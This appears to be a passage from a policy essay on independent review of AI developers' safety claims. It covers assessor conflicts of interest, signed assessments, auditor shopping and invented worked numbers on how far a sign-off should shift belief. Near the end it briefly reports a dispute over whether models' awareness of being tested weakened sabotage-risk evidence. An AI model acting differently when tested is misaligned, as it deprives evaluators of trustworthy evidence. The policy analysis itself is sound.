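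It may be hard to find enough qualified people who have no ties to the developers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that talented assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may depend on one company for repeat business or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

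Outsiders would want to know about some of the 2026 assessors' ties to AI companies. Accenture is Anthropic's business partner as well as its paid evaluator, and Tom's Guide reported that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He counts the refusal in Goodfire's favour, though he thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

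Barring everyone with a tie would make reviewers more independent but even scarcer. The nuclear programme faced the same choice and often accepted insiders. Strategic Command's advisory panel consists mostly of retired insiders, and the National Academies committee praised the panel's yearly review on the word of committee members who had been associated with it. Brundage and colleagues would instead require assessors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. It would also help to mix people who have built models, who know where the weak points are likely to be, with academics from other fields, who are less likely to share the builders' assumptions.

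Someone also has to pay for the review, and there may still be too few reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic had compared its METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures built on decades of experience. Six people are too few to audit a whole company, but they may be enough to check one claim. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for the state and banks don't choose them.

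### A signed assessment

A laboratory director's yearly letter is credible because a named person has to answer fixed questions, report anything that made an accurate judgement difficult, and send the letter to people who may not change it. AI developers publish risk reports, but Reuters noted that the White House accord did not specify how outside reviews of their work should be done.

The nuclear law doesn't require the rival laboratory's director to sign. A law on AI could go further and require two letters about the same model, one from the developer's head of safety and one from the outside reviewers, with both sent unedited to a government office and a congressional committee. Officials would then see any disagreement in the critics' own words. The public would need a short open version of each letter, which Congress never required for warheads.

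Yearly letters would be too slow for AI, though. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered the models of mid-July. Six weeks before that review appeared, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. This seems workable, because the useful part of the nuclear timetable is that directors must report whether or not the news is good, and the interval can be shorter than a year. A company that publishes an assessment only when it launches a product can choose when to report.

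*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer worried about human extinction, argues that outside evaluation by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute mostly helps the AI companies. A reader replied in the comments that existing evaluators make it easier to pass binding laws, since lawmakers would only have to make cooperation with them compulsory. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on lawmakers. In the meantime, a favourable review helps the company immediately, and the company could quote a reviewer's signature in public while leaving out the conditions attached. The review's value to everyone else depends on whether they would have heard about an unfavourable one.

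### How much a sign-off should change a reader's mind

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks a safety claim has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The reviewers approve 95 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones. (In the earlier example of two laboratories with some shared mistakes, both missed an error 24 percent of the time.)

Of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. The reviewers approve 760 of the true claims and 48 of the false ones. After a sign-off, the chance that the claim is wrong is therefore

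48 / (760 + 48) = 0.059

or about 6 percent. The review has cut the reader's doubt from one in five to about one in 17.

If the reviewers are more lenient, or share more of the developer's blind spots, they might approve 40 percent of false claims. They would then approve 80 false claims along with the same 760 true ones, and about 10 percent of the approved claims would be false.

Now suppose the company can withhold an unfavourable review and hire another team. If it keeps hiring teams until one approves, all 1,000 claims will eventually pass, including the 200 false ones. The chance that an approved claim is false is then back to 20 percent, even though every reviewer was honest. With only two attempts, if the teams make their mistakes independently, about 42 percent of false claims will convince at least one team, and the chance that an approved claim is false is again nearly 10 percent.

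Withholding evidence from the reviewers has a similar effect. Suppose half of the false claims have errors that show up only in records the reviewers never saw. The reviewers would approve these 100 claims as readily as true ones, so 95 would pass, along with 24 of the other 100. That makes 119 false claims among 879 approvals, or about 13.5 percent.

How much a sign-off persuades readers also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be false as true will still put the chance of error at about 20 percent after the best of these reviews. The same sign-off might satisfy an official who already trusts the developer and leave a critic unconvinced, and both would be reasonable.

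### What an outsider needs to know

An outsider who cannot read a secret review should at least know who chose the reviewers and whether anyone else reviewed the same claim. A company that picks its own reviewers may prefer lenient ones, and if it can hide earlier reviews, even a strict reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A public register that listed each review before it started would make unfavourable reviews harder to hide.

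The outsider also needs to know what the reviewers saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and think nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two. Stating the level would give the public a useful short summary, though an official would want the full list of documents and interviews.

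Reviewers can provide some of this information themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR added that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so readers know not to treat its review as approval of the secrecy.

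It also matters whether the reviewers may publish a disagreement. In May 2026 METR (2026) released both its original review of an Anthropic report and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see the original criticism even if the company later fixed the problem.

Even reviewers who are allowed to disagree may hold back if they fear losing their access. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation, among other conditions. A legal right of access would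 help more, because reviewers would not depend on the company to invite them back.

Finally, outsiders should know how often the reviewers have rejected claims. In the first version of the example, they would reject 192 of the 1,000 claims, or about one in five. At that rate, the chance of approving 20 in a row is only about 1.4 percent, so a reader who saw such a run should wonder why. The claims may have been better than the reader assumed, perhaps because developers fixed their mistakes before the review, or the reviewers may have been too lenient.

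The number of claims reviewers reject doesn't by itself show that they can tell true claims from false ones. Reviewers who rejected half of all claims at random would look strict, but 100 of the 500 claims they approved would be false, the same 20 percent as before review. Readers therefore need to know why claims were rejected as well as how many.

METR has a short public record of this kind, with five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Its verdicts are hard to count as yes or no, and a tally of approvals would hide its objections. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a machine-written summary of the March 2026 review, lists disagreements over whether models' awareness of tests had weakened the evidence. In November, METR also objected that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. Still,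 the public knows more about METR's disagreements with Anthropic than about any nuclear red team's disagreements with its director.

Officials can usually learn all these things by asking, but the public can learn them only if someone publishes them. Publishing them would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Publishing more instead

Open publication would make much of this unnecessary, because readers would not have to trust reviewers whose evidence they couldn't see. People no company would have picked as reviewers could also criticize the claim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, researchers ask AI companies to give legal and technical protection to anyone who studies their models in good faith. Warhead designers could never have invited strangers to study their work, but millions of people already use AI models, and some of them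 will think of tests that six embedded reviewers did not.

Brundage and colleagues reply that transparency alone is not enough, since many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also want to stop developers from gaming the audit criteria, and public test questions make gaming easier. As with Astra, outsiders who test a released model mostly learn about its safeguards. These are good reasons to keep some review secret, particularly for biological weapons and unpatched software flaws.

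These arrangements don't justify the current amount of secrecy. A company can publish how many people took part in a trial, how graders marked the answers, how often a safeguard failed and how sure its own staff were, without publishing instructions for making a virus. It could separate what it withholds for safety from what it withholds for commercial reasons, and let reviewers say whether it had sorted each passage correctly. Publishing the rest would also leave the reviewers less to check, so six people might be enough.
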